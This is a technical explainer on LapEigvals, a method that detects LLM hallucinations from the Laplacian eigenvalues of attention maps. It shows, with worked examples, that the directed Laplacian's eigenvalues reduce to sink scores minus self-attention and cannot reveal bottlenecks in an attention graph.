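# Laplacian eigenvalues of attention graphs as features for hallucination detection

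## Attention maps, graph Laplacians and hallucination detectors

Large language models sometimes give answers that read well but are wrong, which researchers call hallucinations. A hallucination detector estimates how likely an answer is to be one. Some detectors use only the text of the answer, while others use quantities from inside the model, such as its attention maps, which are tables of numbers recording how strongly each piece of a text draws on the pieces before it. An attention map can be treated as a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted links. Mathematicians have long summarised the shape of a graph by the eigenvalues of a matrix called its Laplacian. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs Using Spectral Features of Attention Maps* (Binkowski, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) presents LapEigvals, a method that computes these eigenvalues for every attention map behind an answer and trains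 a small classifier to predict from them whether the answer is wrong.

### The attention map as a graph

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and represents each token by a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates all of them. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. After the final layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to predict the next token. It draws a token from that prediction, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

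Each layer contains several attention heads, and a large model has hundreds or thousands in total. The heads in a layer work in parallel and mix information from other tokens into each hidden state. Another network in the layer then transforms each hidden state separately, so attention is the only mechanism that moves information between tokens, as Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) note in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* This makes attention a natural place to look for signs that a model is no longer using information from its prompt.

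For each pair of tokens, a head computes a score s_ij, which is high when token j holds the kind of information that token i is set up to receive. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(s_ik)

The head then adds to token i a weighted average of vectors (the "value" vectors) from the tokens it attends to. The attention map is the matrix A of these weights, with a_ij, the weight token i gives to token j, in row i and column j. No entry is negative, because exponentials are positive, and each row sums to 1, because softmax divides by the total. The sum runs only over tokens up to i, since a token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. All entries above the diagonal are therefore zero, and the map is called causal. An invented map for a four-token text has this form:

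| | start marker | "Rome" | "is" | "old" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **start marker** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **"Rome"** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| **"is"** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| **"old"** | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

An attention map defines a graph whose nodes are the tokens, with a link of weight a_ij from token i to token j wherever that weight is not zero. Diagonal entries are links from a token to itself. *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks* (Barbero, Banino and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a probabilistic directed graph, since row i gives the probabilities for the next step of a random walk from token i. Information travels in the opposite direction to the links, from the token that receives attention to the token that gives it. Each answer yields one graph for every head in every layer, all with the same nodes, which normally include the tokens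 of both the prompt and the answer.

### Attention sinks

In the table above, the first column holds most of the weight, as it often does in real attention maps. An attention sink is a token, often the first, that receives a large share of attention regardless of its meaning. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress that a token is a sink only if it also carries little information, as start markers and punctuation do.

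The usual measure is the sink score, the average attention a token receives from the tokens that can attend to it. For the start marker in the table it is (1 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.725, and for "Rome" it is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.167. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink when the first token's average exceeded 0.3. By that test, 99% of the heads in LLaMA3-8B had a sink on ordinary text and 91% had one on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on what the text is about. The figure fell to zero when the input was a single repeated token.

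Softmax partly explains attention sinks. Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so a head has to put its weight somewhere even when no earlier token is relevant. In their 2025 paper, Barbero and colleagues examined a head in Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start marker. The start marker's value vector is very small, so attending to it changes almost nothing. They argue that sinks keep a deep model from blending its tokens together too much. When they replaced one word in a prompt, the change spread much further through the hidden states if they had also removed the start marker. This result fits their account, though removing the marker may also disturb the model in other ways.

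Sinks can receive most of the attention in a map. In a typical prompt to Llama 405B, the start marker received almost 80% of all attention. Sinks have also proved hard to remove by changing the model's design. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes trying a separate learnable slot for spare attention, but the first token still acted as a sink in several heads, and the developers left the slot out of their final design. Any statistic of an attention graph may therefore be computed on a graph in which one uninformative node holds most of the weight.

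### The Laplacian of an undirected graph

The ordinary Laplacian belongs to undirected graphs, in which the link between nodes i and j has one weight, w_ij = w_ji. The construction below follows von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*. Put the weights into a matrix W. The degree of a node is the sum of the weights in its row, and D is the matrix with the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The Laplacian is

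L = D − W

A link from a node to itself adds the same amount to D and to W, so it cancels out in L.

Suppose that each node i carries a number f_i, and write f for the vector of these numbers. Then

fᵀLf = ½ Σ w_ij (f_i − f_j)²

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes and the factor ½ corrects for counting each link twice. The result is small when strongly linked nodes carry similar numbers. An eigenvalue of L is a number λ for which some nonzero vector f satisfies Lf = λf, and if f has length 1, λ is exactly the value of this expression. It follows that no eigenvalue is negative. It also follows that the smallest eigenvalue is always 0, because a vector that gives every node the same number makes every difference vanish. If the graph consists of two separate pieces, one can put a different constant on each piece and still get 0, so the eigenvalue 0 occurs twice. In general it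 occurs once for every connected piece.

The second-smallest eigenvalue therefore shows how close a graph is to being disconnected. Fiedler (1973), in *Algebraic connectivity of graphs*, studied it for graphs with unweighted links and showed that it is zero exactly when the graph is disconnected. It is now called the Fiedler value. It is also the smallest value of fᵀLf when f has length 1 and its entries sum to zero. Such an f must be positive on some nodes and negative on others, and fᵀLf is smallest when f changes sign across links that are few or weak.

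Take four nodes in a line, joined by links of weight 1, w and 1. The Laplacian is

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | −1 | 1 + w | −w | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | −w | 1 + w | −1 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |

The line is symmetric, so we can find all its eigenvalues from vectors of the form (a, b, b, a) and (a, b, −b, −a). The first form gives the eigenvalues 0 and 2. For the second, the four equations in Lf = λf reduce to two, a − b = λa and −a + (1 + 2w)b = λb, with the solutions λ = 1 + w ± √(1 + w²). The Fiedler value is the smaller solution, 1 + w − √(1 + w²).

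| Middle weight w | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.586, 2, 3.414 |
| 0.1 | 0, 0.095, 2, 2.105 |
| 0 | 0, 0, 2, 2 |

Weakening the middle link from 1 to 0.1 lowers the Fiedler value from 0.586 to 0.095, and cutting the link lowers it to zero. The eigenvector shows where the weak link is. At a weight of 0.1, it is proportional to (1, 0.905, −0.905, −1), so it is nearly constant on each half of the line and jumps between them.

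By contrast, the largest eigenvalue mostly reflects the degree of the best-connected node. Fiedler proved that in a graph of n nodes it lies between n/(n − 1) times the highest degree and twice the highest degree. It also drops in the example, from 3.414 to 2.105, but only because weakening the link lowers the degrees of the two middle nodes.

Cheeger's inequality makes the connection between small eigenvalues and weak places precise. For any division of the nodes into two groups, take the weight of the links between the groups and divide it by the total degree of the group whose total is smaller. The lowest ratio that any division achieves is the Cheeger constant h, and a small h means that the graph has a bottleneck. In the form that *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) gives,

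h²/2 ≤ λ₂ ≤ 2h

where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalised Laplacian, a version of L rescaled by the degrees. In the four-node line with w = 0.1, the best cut removes a weight of 0.1 and leaves a total degree of 2.1 on each side, so h is 0.048. The inequality then puts λ₂ between 0.001 and 0.095, and its true value is 0.091. The lower limit is loose, but the two quantities cannot drift far apart: a graph with a severe bottleneck must have a small λ₂, and a graph with a very small λ₂ must have a bottleneck.

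None of this automatically applies to attention maps, because their links have a direction. Von Luxburg warned in 2007 that authors use the name "graph Laplacian" for different matrices, and work on attention has added more. LapEigvals uses a matrix that keeps the direction of attention, while other detectors first average the map with its transpose to make it symmetric, so the eigenvalues of these matrices measure different things.

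### Labels for answers

To build or test a detector, researchers need answers already labeled as hallucinated or correct. The labeling standard depends on the task. An answer to a factual question is a hallucination if it is false. A summary, or an answer based on a supplied document, is a hallucination if the source does not support it, even if it is true.

Most of the data comes from question-answering collections such as TriviaQA, which supply a reference answer to each question. The cheapest way to label a model's answer is to measure how many words it shares with the reference. ROUGE, a common measure of this kind, can mislabel a correct answer that uses different words or a wrong answer that repeats most of the reference. Human annotators can judge the meaning, but they are slow and expensive. Many recent studies therefore use a second language model, known as a judge, to label the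 answers.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) checks ROUGE and a judge model against human annotators on 200 answers by a Mistral model. With the usual threshold of 0.3, ROUGE was mostly right when it marked an answer as a hallucination, but it missed many hallucinations. The judge missed far fewer and was also precise. The judge clearly did better, but the gap is probably smaller on everyday answers because the sample deliberately included cases in which the two methods disagreed.

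A judge still needs a rule for answers that are neither right nor wrong, such as "I don't know". Binkowski and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini sort answers into hallucinations, non-hallucinations and a third class, "rejected", for refusals and other unclear cases. In *CHORD* (2026), a detection method with its own labelling protocol, the judge also separates refusals, but the protocol then groups them with the correct answers, on the grounds that admitting uncertainty is not a confident error. A detector tested under CHORD's rule has to distinguish hallucinations from refusals as well as from correct answers. Two studies that use the same questions and model can therefore report different results for the same detector.

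### Training-free scores and probes

A training-free score is a number computed from a single answer without fitting a classifier. AttentionScore (Sriramanan et al., 2024), for example, averages the logarithm of each token's attention weight on itself. To use such a score, researchers must decide whether high or low values indicate a hallucination, and they often must also choose a layer and a threshold. They sometimes use labelled answers to make these choices, so a training-free score may still depend on labels.

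A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal quantities. The usual choice is logistic regression, which multiplies each input number z_j by a learned weight β_j, adds the products and a constant β₀, and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + Σ β_j z_j)))

Researchers fit the probe's weights on one set of labelled answers and test it on another. A probe can combine thousands of numbers from different heads and learn separately for each whether high or low values suggest hallucination. A single average would cancel opposite tendencies in different heads. However, a probe needs labelled examples, and with so many inputs it can also pick up accidental features of its training data. Binkowski and colleagues add that their probe cannot be used on a model with a different number of layers or heads, since the inputs would no longer correspond.

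*Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) compares both kinds of detector. It tests AttentionScore unchanged, along with a version that feeds the same logarithms to a probe separately for each head. Both start from the same entries of the attention map, so a difference between their results reflects the probe's training and its more detailed input.

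### AUROC

Nearly all of these studies report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores above a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two hallucinated answers score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative score gets 0.5 on average. Reversing the direction of the score in this example would give 0.17, so an AUROC well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to be lower for hallucinated answers.

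AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. It requires no threshold and does not change with the share of hallucinations in the data, which makes it convenient for comparing detectors. However, it does not show how many of a detector's warnings are correct, which matters in use. If 50 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, a threshold that catches 80% of the hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of the correct answers will flag 40 hallucinations and 190 correct answers, so only about one warning in six is justified.

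### The conjecture behind LapEigvals

The idea connecting Laplacians with hallucinations comes from research on graph neural networks, which pass information along the links of a graph. When much of that information has to pass through a bottleneck, some of it is lost, which is called over-squashing. *Understanding over-squashing and bottlenecks on graphs via curvature* (2021) relates such bottlenecks to the Cheeger constant and to the spectral gap, the distance between the Laplacian's trivial eigenvalue 0 and the next one. *Understanding Oversquashing in GNNs through the Lens of Effective Resistance* (2023) extends the argument from the normalised Laplacian to the ordinary one, where the spectral gap is the Fiedler value.

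Barbero and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in language models. They asked Gemini 1.5 for the last element of a long row of ones that ended in a single zero. By 300 elements, the model had begun to answer "one", although the zero was at the very end of the prompt. They trace such errors to hidden states that become almost identical for different prompts, and to a causal structure that gives early tokens many more routes to the final prediction than late ones.

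Binkowski and colleagues cite all three papers as motivation for LapEigvals. They conjecture that hallucinations may accompany a bottleneck that disturbs the flow of information between tokens. If so, the eigenvalues of a Laplacian built from the attention map might reflect that bottleneck.

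## Reading eigenvalues off a causal attention map

### Obtaining the maps

To test this conjecture, researchers need the attention maps, which a commercial service that returns only text does not supply. LapEigvals therefore works only on models whose weights are public, which Binkowski and colleagues list among its limitations. In *FlashAttention with Statistics*, Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026) instead run the prompt and the finished answer through a second, smaller open model and use that model's maps. These maps record how the second model reads the answer rather than how the first one wrote it. They use the maps to judge whether a supplied document supports the answer, which does not require access to the model that wrote it.

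Even with an open model, the software normally discards the maps. In the Transformers library, which Binkowski and colleagues used, the user has to switch on attention outputs and choose an implementation of attention that computes every map in full. During generation, each map arrives as a block for the prompt, followed by one row per generated token. Running the prompt and answer through the model again in a single pass is often simpler, and it gives the same maps apart from rounding because later tokens cannot affect earlier rows.

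Memory is the main obstacle. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models have 32 layers with 32 heads each. At 2 bytes per weight, the maps for a text of T tokens occupy

32 × 32 × T² × 2 bytes

This comes to about 2 GB at 1,000 tokens and 131 GB at 8,000. Binkowski and colleagues collected their maps on a single graphics card, which they report had 40 GB of memory. The maps alone would fill that at about 4,400 tokens, so the card had enough memory for short questions but would not have had enough for long documents.

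The entries above the diagonal are all zero, so leaving them out halves the memory needed. A detector that treats each head separately can also process one layer at a time and delete its maps before moving on, which reduces the requirement at 8,000 tokens to about 4 GB. At 32,000 tokens, though, a single layer needs more than 60 GB. The features a detector keeps take up far less space. *MMD-Flagger* (2025), which used the released LapEigvals code to extract features for its own detector, kept 10 or 100 eigenvalues per head. For a model with 1,024 heads, that is 10,240 or 102,400 numbers per answer, whatever the length of the text.

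### Column averages without a stored map

As the derivation below shows, LapEigvals needs only two numbers per token from each map, the average attention the token receives (a column average) and the attention it gives itself (a diagonal entry). A program can collect both without storing the map. When the model generates a token, each head produces one new row. The program adds that row to a running total for each column, keeps the row's last entry, and deletes the rest. It can process the prompt the same way, a few rows at a time. At the end, it divides each total by the number of tokens that could have contributed to it.

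This is harder with fused attention kernels, which are graphics processor programs that speed up attention by computing the scores, the softmax and the weighted average of value vectors in one operation. FlashAttention, a widely used kernel, processes the scores in small blocks and never writes the full matrix of scores or weights to the device's memory, as *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (2026) explains. FlashAttention keeps a running total of the exponentials in each row and rescales its partial results as the total grows.

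A row's weights are therefore unknown until the kernel reaches the end of the row. Suppose a token's scores for three tokens are 2, 0 and 1. After the first two scores, the first token's weight appears to be e² / (e² + 1) = 0.881. The third score enlarges the denominator, and the weight falls to 0.665. By then the kernel has discarded the earlier scores. It also cannot correct a column total afterwards with a single factor, because each row needs a different correction.

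FlashAttention does, however, save one number for each row, the logarithm of the sum of its exponentials:

LSE_i = log Σ_{k ≤ i} exp(s_ik)

Each score in the row then gives its weight, a_ij = exp(s_ij − LSE_i). In the example LSE is 2.408, and exp(2 − 2.408) gives 0.665 again. Volodichev and colleagues use this in a second pass, which recomputes every score, converts it to a weight and adds it to the total for its column. The second pass skips the value vectors, so it needs only half the multiplications of the first, but it evaluates all the exponentials again and takes nearly as long. The diagonal takes much less computation, because it needs only one score per row. *Learning how to Forget* (2026), a paper on sparse attention for long texts, also computes column totals block by block. It normalises each block separately and corrects the rows once their final totals are known.

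For a single attention layer, Volodichev and colleagues measured an overhead of 16% to 87% when they computed column totals together with a set of statistics that require less computation. The overhead is lower for a whole model, since attention is only part of the computation. Collecting the statistics behind five published detectors from every head of Qwen3-8B added 16% to the running time at 2,000 tokens and 1.4% at 35,000. On one text of about 7,200 tokens, of which 785 belonged to the answer, their method added 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory, while storing the weights added 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB. Their method was also three to four orders of magnitude more accurate, because a stored map rounds each weight to 16 bits before the weights are summed.

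These figures cover only the answer rows, so the column totals leave out attention between prompt tokens, which LapEigvals includes. An exact version for LapEigvals would take more computation when the prompt is long.

### The directed Laplacian

In LapEigvals, the Laplacian of an attention map A is

L = D − A

where D is a diagonal matrix with the entries

d_ii = (a_ii + a_{i+1,i} + … + a_Ti) / n_i

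and n_i = T − i + 1 is the number of tokens that can attend to token i, namely token i itself and all later ones. Each d_ii is thus the average attention that token i receives. This matrix is the directed Laplacian. It is not symmetric, and all its entries above the diagonal are zero.

A directed graph offers several choices for D. *What is a proper graph Laplacian?* describes two standard ones, in which D holds the total weight of the links either entering or leaving each node. In an attention map, one of these totals is a row sum and the other a column sum. Binkowski and colleagues rejected the row sums because softmax makes them all equal to 1. They used the column sums, which they call out-degrees because their links follow the flow of information, not the direction of attention. They divided each column sum by n_i, since otherwise an early token in a long text would have a large degree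 simply because many tokens come after it.

The paper defines the divisor as the number of nonzero entries in the column. For an ordinary causal map this equals n_i, because softmax never gives an unmasked token a weight of exactly zero. In practice, the software may round a very small weight down to zero, which lowers the count and slightly raises the average. In a head that attends only to a fixed window of recent tokens, the count correctly leaves out later tokens that cannot attend to token i.

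The paper misprints the masked entries of A, those with j > i, as 1. They must be 0, or the rows would not sum to 1 and the matrix would not be triangular. *MMD-Flagger* calls the Laplacian normalised, but it is normalised only through the division by n_i and differs from the normalised Laplacian in Cheeger's inequality.

### Why the eigenvalues lie on the diagonal

A number λ is an eigenvalue of L when L − λI has determinant zero, where I is the identity matrix. Since L is lower triangular, so is L − λI, and its first row has only one entry that can differ from zero, l_11 − λ. Expanding the determinant along that row gives l_11 − λ times the determinant of the matrix that remains after the first row and column are removed. The remaining matrix is also lower triangular, so the same step applies again, and after T steps

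det(L − λI) = (l_11 − λ)(l_22 − λ) … (l_TT − λ)

The product is zero exactly when λ equals one of the diagonal entries. The eigenvalues of the directed Laplacian are therefore

λ_i = d_ii − a_ii

Each token has one eigenvalue, equal to the average attention it receives minus the attention it gives itself. The eigenvalues can therefore be computed from the attention map's column totals and diagonal, without a general eigenvalue routine. For one head at 1,000 tokens, the column totals take about half a million additions, while a general routine would take on the order of a billion operations.

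The average in d_ii includes the token's attention to itself, so part of a_ii cancels. If m_i is the average attention that token i receives from later tokens only, then

λ_i = (1 − 1/n_i)(m_i − a_ii)

An eigenvalue is positive when later tokens, on average, attend to its token more than that token attends to itself. The factor in front limits how large the eigenvalue can be. The limit is close to 1 for a token near the start of a long text, 0.5 for the second-to-last token, and 0 for the last token.

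Consider two invented maps for a text of four tokens, with the zeros above the diagonal left out:

| | Map P | Map Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Token 1 attends** | 1 | 1 |
| **Token 2 attends** | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.2 |
| **Token 3 attends** | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 |
| **Token 4 attends** | 0.1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 |

The columns have the same sums in both maps, and so do the diagonals, so one calculation serves for both:

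| Token | Total received | Average received | Attention to itself | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 0.65 | 1 | −0.35 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.2 | 0.067 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

The maps nevertheless route attention differently. Token 4, from which the model predicts the next token, gives half its attention to token 2 in P and to token 1 in Q. If token 1 is a start marker and token 2 is the key word of a question, this difference could well affect the answer, but it does not change the eigenvalues. The symmetrised Laplacians of the two maps do have different Fiedler values.

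Much larger differences can disappear in the same way. Because each row must sum to 1, a causal map of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 independent weights. The directed Laplacian reduces them to 1,000 eigenvalues, one of which is always zero. LapEigvals then sorts the eigenvalues and keeps only the largest ones, which also discards which token each one came from.

The choice of D decides what the eigenvalues measure. The argument about triangular matrices holds for any diagonal D, so it is easy to compare the alternatives on map P:

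| Entries of D | Eigenvalue for token i | Eigenvalues of P |
|---|---|---|
| Row sums | 1 − attention to itself | 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
| Column sums | total attention from later tokens | 1.6, 0.6, 0.2, 0 |
| Column averages (LapEigvals) | average attention received − attention to itself | −0.35, 0.067, 0, 0 |

If D is built from row sums, it is the identity matrix and the Laplacian is I − A. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (Zhang and Papyan, 2026) uses this matrix in place of the attention map in some of a model's heads. Its eigenvalues would give a detector no information beyond the diagonal of A. Any information about the attention that tokens receive from one another enters the LapEigvals features through the column averages in D.

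### Sink scores and self-attention

The average attention a token receives is also its sink score, s_i. It follows that

λ_i = s_i − a_ii

Binkowski and colleagues derive this identity in their 2026 paper on attention sinks, which introduces SinkProbe, a probe trained on the largest sink scores of every head. The identity follows from algebra and holds for every causal map, whether or not the answer is a hallucination. The eigenvalues that the 2025 paper motivated with bottlenecks in graphs are therefore sink scores minus self-attention.

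The 2026 paper gives the divisor of the sink score as T − i, which appears to be a slip, because the sum runs from token i to token T and has T − i + 1 terms. The printed divisor would be correct if tokens were numbered from 0, as they usually are in program code, but the paper numbers them from 1. It would give the first token of map P a sink score of 0.867 instead of 0.65 and would require dividing by zero for the last token. The definition agrees with the one in the LapEigvals paper when the divisor is n_i.

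Subtracting self-attention matters most for the first token. That token can attend only to itself, so a_11 is always 1 and its eigenvalue is s_1 − 1. A sink score cannot exceed 1, so this eigenvalue is never positive, and it reaches 0 only if every token attends only to the first. A start marker that receives 80% of the attention on average has an eigenvalue of −0.2, and a stronger sink has an eigenvalue closer to 0.

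The last token's eigenvalue is always 0 because no other token can attend to it, so a head's largest eigenvalue is never negative. The start marker normally has a negative eigenvalue, so it ranks below the last token. In a long text, it may also rank below hundreds of ordinary tokens whose self-attention only slightly exceeds the attention they receive. LapEigvals can then leave the strongest sink in the map out of its features. SinkProbe ranks the same tokens by sink score alone, and its top-ranked token is almost always in the prompt, typically the start marker.

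The start marker still affects the LapEigvals features indirectly. Each row sums to 1, so the more attention the marker receives, the less remains for other tokens. A token has a high eigenvalue when much of the later text attends to it and it attends little to itself. Both a punctuation mark that serves as a second sink and a name that the rest of the answer repeatedly refers to would fit this description, so the eigenvalue alone cannot distinguish between them.

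### Why the facts about connectivity do not carry over

The Laplacian of an undirected graph always has the eigenvalue 0 because each of its rows sums to zero. In *On the spectra of nonsymmetric Laplacian matrices*, Agaev and Chebotarev (2005) keep this property for directed graphs by requiring zero row sums and no positive off-diagonal entries. The directed Laplacian of LapEigvals has no positive off-diagonal entries, but its rows do not sum to zero. Row i sums to d_ii − 1, which for map P gives −0.35, −0.733, −0.8 and −0.8. Its columns do not sum to zero either, because D holds averages rather than totals.

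As a result, the usual interpretation of the eigenvalues does not apply. Some of them are negative, which is impossible for an undirected graph with nonnegative weights. The number of zero eigenvalues can differ from the number of connected components. For example, P has two zero eigenvalues, but all its tokens are connected through token 1. The second-smallest eigenvalue has no special role, and Cheeger's inequality does not relate it to bottlenecks.

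A second pair of invented maps makes the problem concrete. The zeros below the diagonal represent weights that are too small to show:

| | Separated map | Mixed map |
|---|---|---|
| **Token 1 attends** | 1 | 1 |
| **Token 2 attends** | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **Token 3 attends** | 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| **Token 4 attends** | 0, 0.8, 0, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0, 0.2 |

In the separated map, there is almost no attention between tokens 1 and 3 and tokens 2 and 4, so the graph has a severe bottleneck. In the mixed map, tokens 3 and 4 both attend equally to tokens 1 and 2. Yet both maps have the same Laplacian eigenvalues, −0.55, −0.4, −0.1 and 0.

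The directed Laplacian's eigenvalues therefore cannot show whether an attention graph has a bottleneck. They may still predict hallucinations, since the attention that tokens receive could differ between right and wrong answers for reasons unrelated to bottlenecks. But accurate predictions by LapEigvals would not be evidence for the bottleneck conjecture that motivated the method.

### Eigenvalues and log-determinants of the raw map

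Binkowski and colleagues compare LapEigvals with AttnEigvals, a probe that uses the largest eigenvalues of the attention map itself. The map is also triangular, so these eigenvalues are its diagonal entries, the self-attention weights a_ii. For both P and Q they are 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2. The largest is always the first token's 1, so the first AttnEigvals feature from each head is the same for every answer.

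The other eigenvalues depend partly on position. If a head paid equal attention to every available token, token i would give itself a weight of 1/i, and the eigenvalues would be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) proves more generally that if a few positions at the start have very large scores and the remaining scores stay within fixed bounds, the eigenvalues for those first positions approach 1 as the text grows, while the smallest eigenvalues shrink in the same harmonic way. With equal attention, no eigenvalue of the directed Laplacian is positive, because later tokens spread their attention over more tokens and give each one less. For four tokens the values are −0.479, −0.139, −0.042 and 0. A positive value therefore shows that the head does not attend equally to all available tokens.

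AttnLogDet, another probe in the comparison, uses the logarithm of the map's determinant. The determinant of a triangular matrix is the product of its diagonal entries, so

log det A = Σ log a_ii

The log-determinant divided by the number of tokens is the average that AttentionScore computes. For P and Q, the determinant is 0.2³ = 0.008 and its logarithm is −4.83. AttnLogDet and AttnEigvals both use the diagonal, but AttnEigvals keeps the largest self-attention weights, while the logarithm in AttnLogDet gives the smallest weights the most influence. A weight of 0.001 contributes −6.9 to the log-determinant, and a weight of 0.2 only −1.6. A weight rounded to zero would make the log-determinant infinite, but computing log a_ii directly as s_ii − LSE_i avoids this.

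Binkowski and colleagues (2026) argue that the log-determinant also reflects attention sinks, because attention that goes to a sink is not available for the diagonal. This is true, but a low log-determinant does not always indicate a sink. A head in which every token attends to the one just before it has very low self-attention and no sink beyond the first couple of tokens, yet its log-determinant can be as low as that of a head with a strong sink. LapEigvals can separate these two heads because it also uses the column averages.

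The singular values of a causal map, unlike its eigenvalues, also depend on the entries below the diagonal. Their squares add up to the sum of all squared weights, which is 2.56 for P and 2.40 for Q. Singular values can therefore distinguish two maps with the same eigenvalues and determinant, but they take far more computation.

The eigenvalues of a raw map are also a poor guide to how information moves through a model. They describe the long-run effect of applying the same map repeatedly, which would leave every token with the content of the first. After two applications of P, the last token still takes 34% of its content from tokens other than the first, even though P's largest eigenvalue after the forced 1 is 0.2, which suggests that only about 0.2² = 4% of the other tokens' influence remains. In Q, which has the same eigenvalues, the last token takes 26%.

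Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, measured this error in trained models on texts of 128 tokens. Li averaged the heads in each layer, multiplied the averaged maps across layers, and compared the surviving influence with the influence predicted from the eigenvalues. In GPT-2 the surviving influence was about 5 × 10⁻⁴, but the prediction was 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In Llama-3-8B the prediction was too low by a factor of about 10¹¹. When Li shuffled the weights within each row of the GPT-2 maps, the error fell to a factor of about 5, so the error comes largely from how trained models arrange their attention.

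These products leave out the skip connections, which carry each token's own hidden state forward. With a simple allowance for them, a large share of the influence survived all 12 layers of GPT-2, but the eigenvalue prediction was still about 300 times too low. Li also points out that multiplying eigenvalues from different maps is a rule of thumb that no theorem supports. The measurements are of raw maps, not the directed Laplacian, but the eigenvalues of both depend only on diagonals and column averages, which do not record the routes between tokens.

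## Symmetrised and normalised Laplacians

Researchers build a symmetric matrix from the attention map so that the eigenvalues depend on which tokens attend to which. Some average the map with its transpose. Others give each token two nodes, one for attending and one for being attended to. Others weight the tokens by the attention they receive. The last two approaches produce the same eigenvalues, up to a square, but the papers that introduced them interpret those eigenvalues in nearly opposite ways.

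### Averaging a map with its transpose

The transpose Aᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a map. The average of the two,

W = ½(A + Aᵀ)

is symmetric. In a causal map, at most one of a_ij and a_ji differs from zero when i and j are different tokens, so each link simply keeps half its weight. The symmetrised Laplacian is L = D − W, where D now holds the row sums of W. It is the ordinary Laplacian of an undirected graph, so the facts about connectivity that fail for LapEigvals hold here.

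This Laplacian separates the maps P and Q, which have identical directed Laplacian eigenvalues:

| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| **Link 1–2** | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| **Link 1–3** | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| **Link 1–4** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Link 2–3** | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| **Link 2–4** | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| **Link 3–4** | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **Diagonal of L** | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.4 |
| **Eigenvalues of L** | 0, 0.452, 0.693, 1.255 | 0, 0.481, 0.728, 1.191 |

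The two Laplacians have the same diagonal, so the difference between the Fiedler values, 0.452 and 0.481, comes entirely from how the tokens are paired. P's Fiedler eigenvector is negative on tokens 1 and 3 and positive on tokens 2 and 4. This matches the map, in which token 3 attends mostly to token 1 and token 4 mostly to token 2. The separated and mixed maps of the previous section have Fiedler values that are further apart, 0 and 0.4, so the symmetrised Laplacian detects the bottleneck that LapEigvals misses.

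Noël (2025), in *A Graph Signal Processing Framework for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, introduced this matrix as a basis for hallucination scores. Noël later applied it to mathematical proofs in *Geometry of Reason* (2026) and to calls to software tools in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild* (2026). In both later papers, Noël interprets a high Fiedler value as a sign of efficient information flow.

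Attention sinks complicate that interpretation. If every token attends only to the first, the graph is a star with links of weight ½, and its Fiedler value is 0.5 for any sequence longer than two tokens. That is higher than the value for P or Q, even though such a head delivers the same content to every token.

The value also has a low ceiling. No later token attends to the last one, so the last diagonal entry of L is (1 − a_TT)/2. Fiedler's bound on the second-smallest eigenvalue then gives

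λ₂ ≤ T/(T − 1) × (1 − a_TT)/2

which is at most 0.667 for four tokens and approaches 0.5 for long texts. Averaging several heads does not raise this limit. Yet Noël's 2025 paper reports mean final-layer Fiedler values of 0.76 to 0.78 for three GPT-2 models on true statements. The matrix that the paper defines cannot produce such values from causal maps of four or more tokens. The software may have used a different scaling, so these numbers should not be compared with Fiedler values from the formula above.

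### Normalising by degree

One possible scaling is the normalised Laplacian,

L_sym = I − D^(−1/2) W D^(−1/2)

which divides each link by the square root of the product of its two tokens' degrees. Self-attention cancels out of D − W, but here it counts, because it adds to a token's degree. The second-smallest eigenvalue is 0.585 for P and 0.704 for Q. For a pure sink of three or more tokens it is 1. Normalising therefore allows values above the ceiling, but it does not stop a sink from looking like good connectivity.

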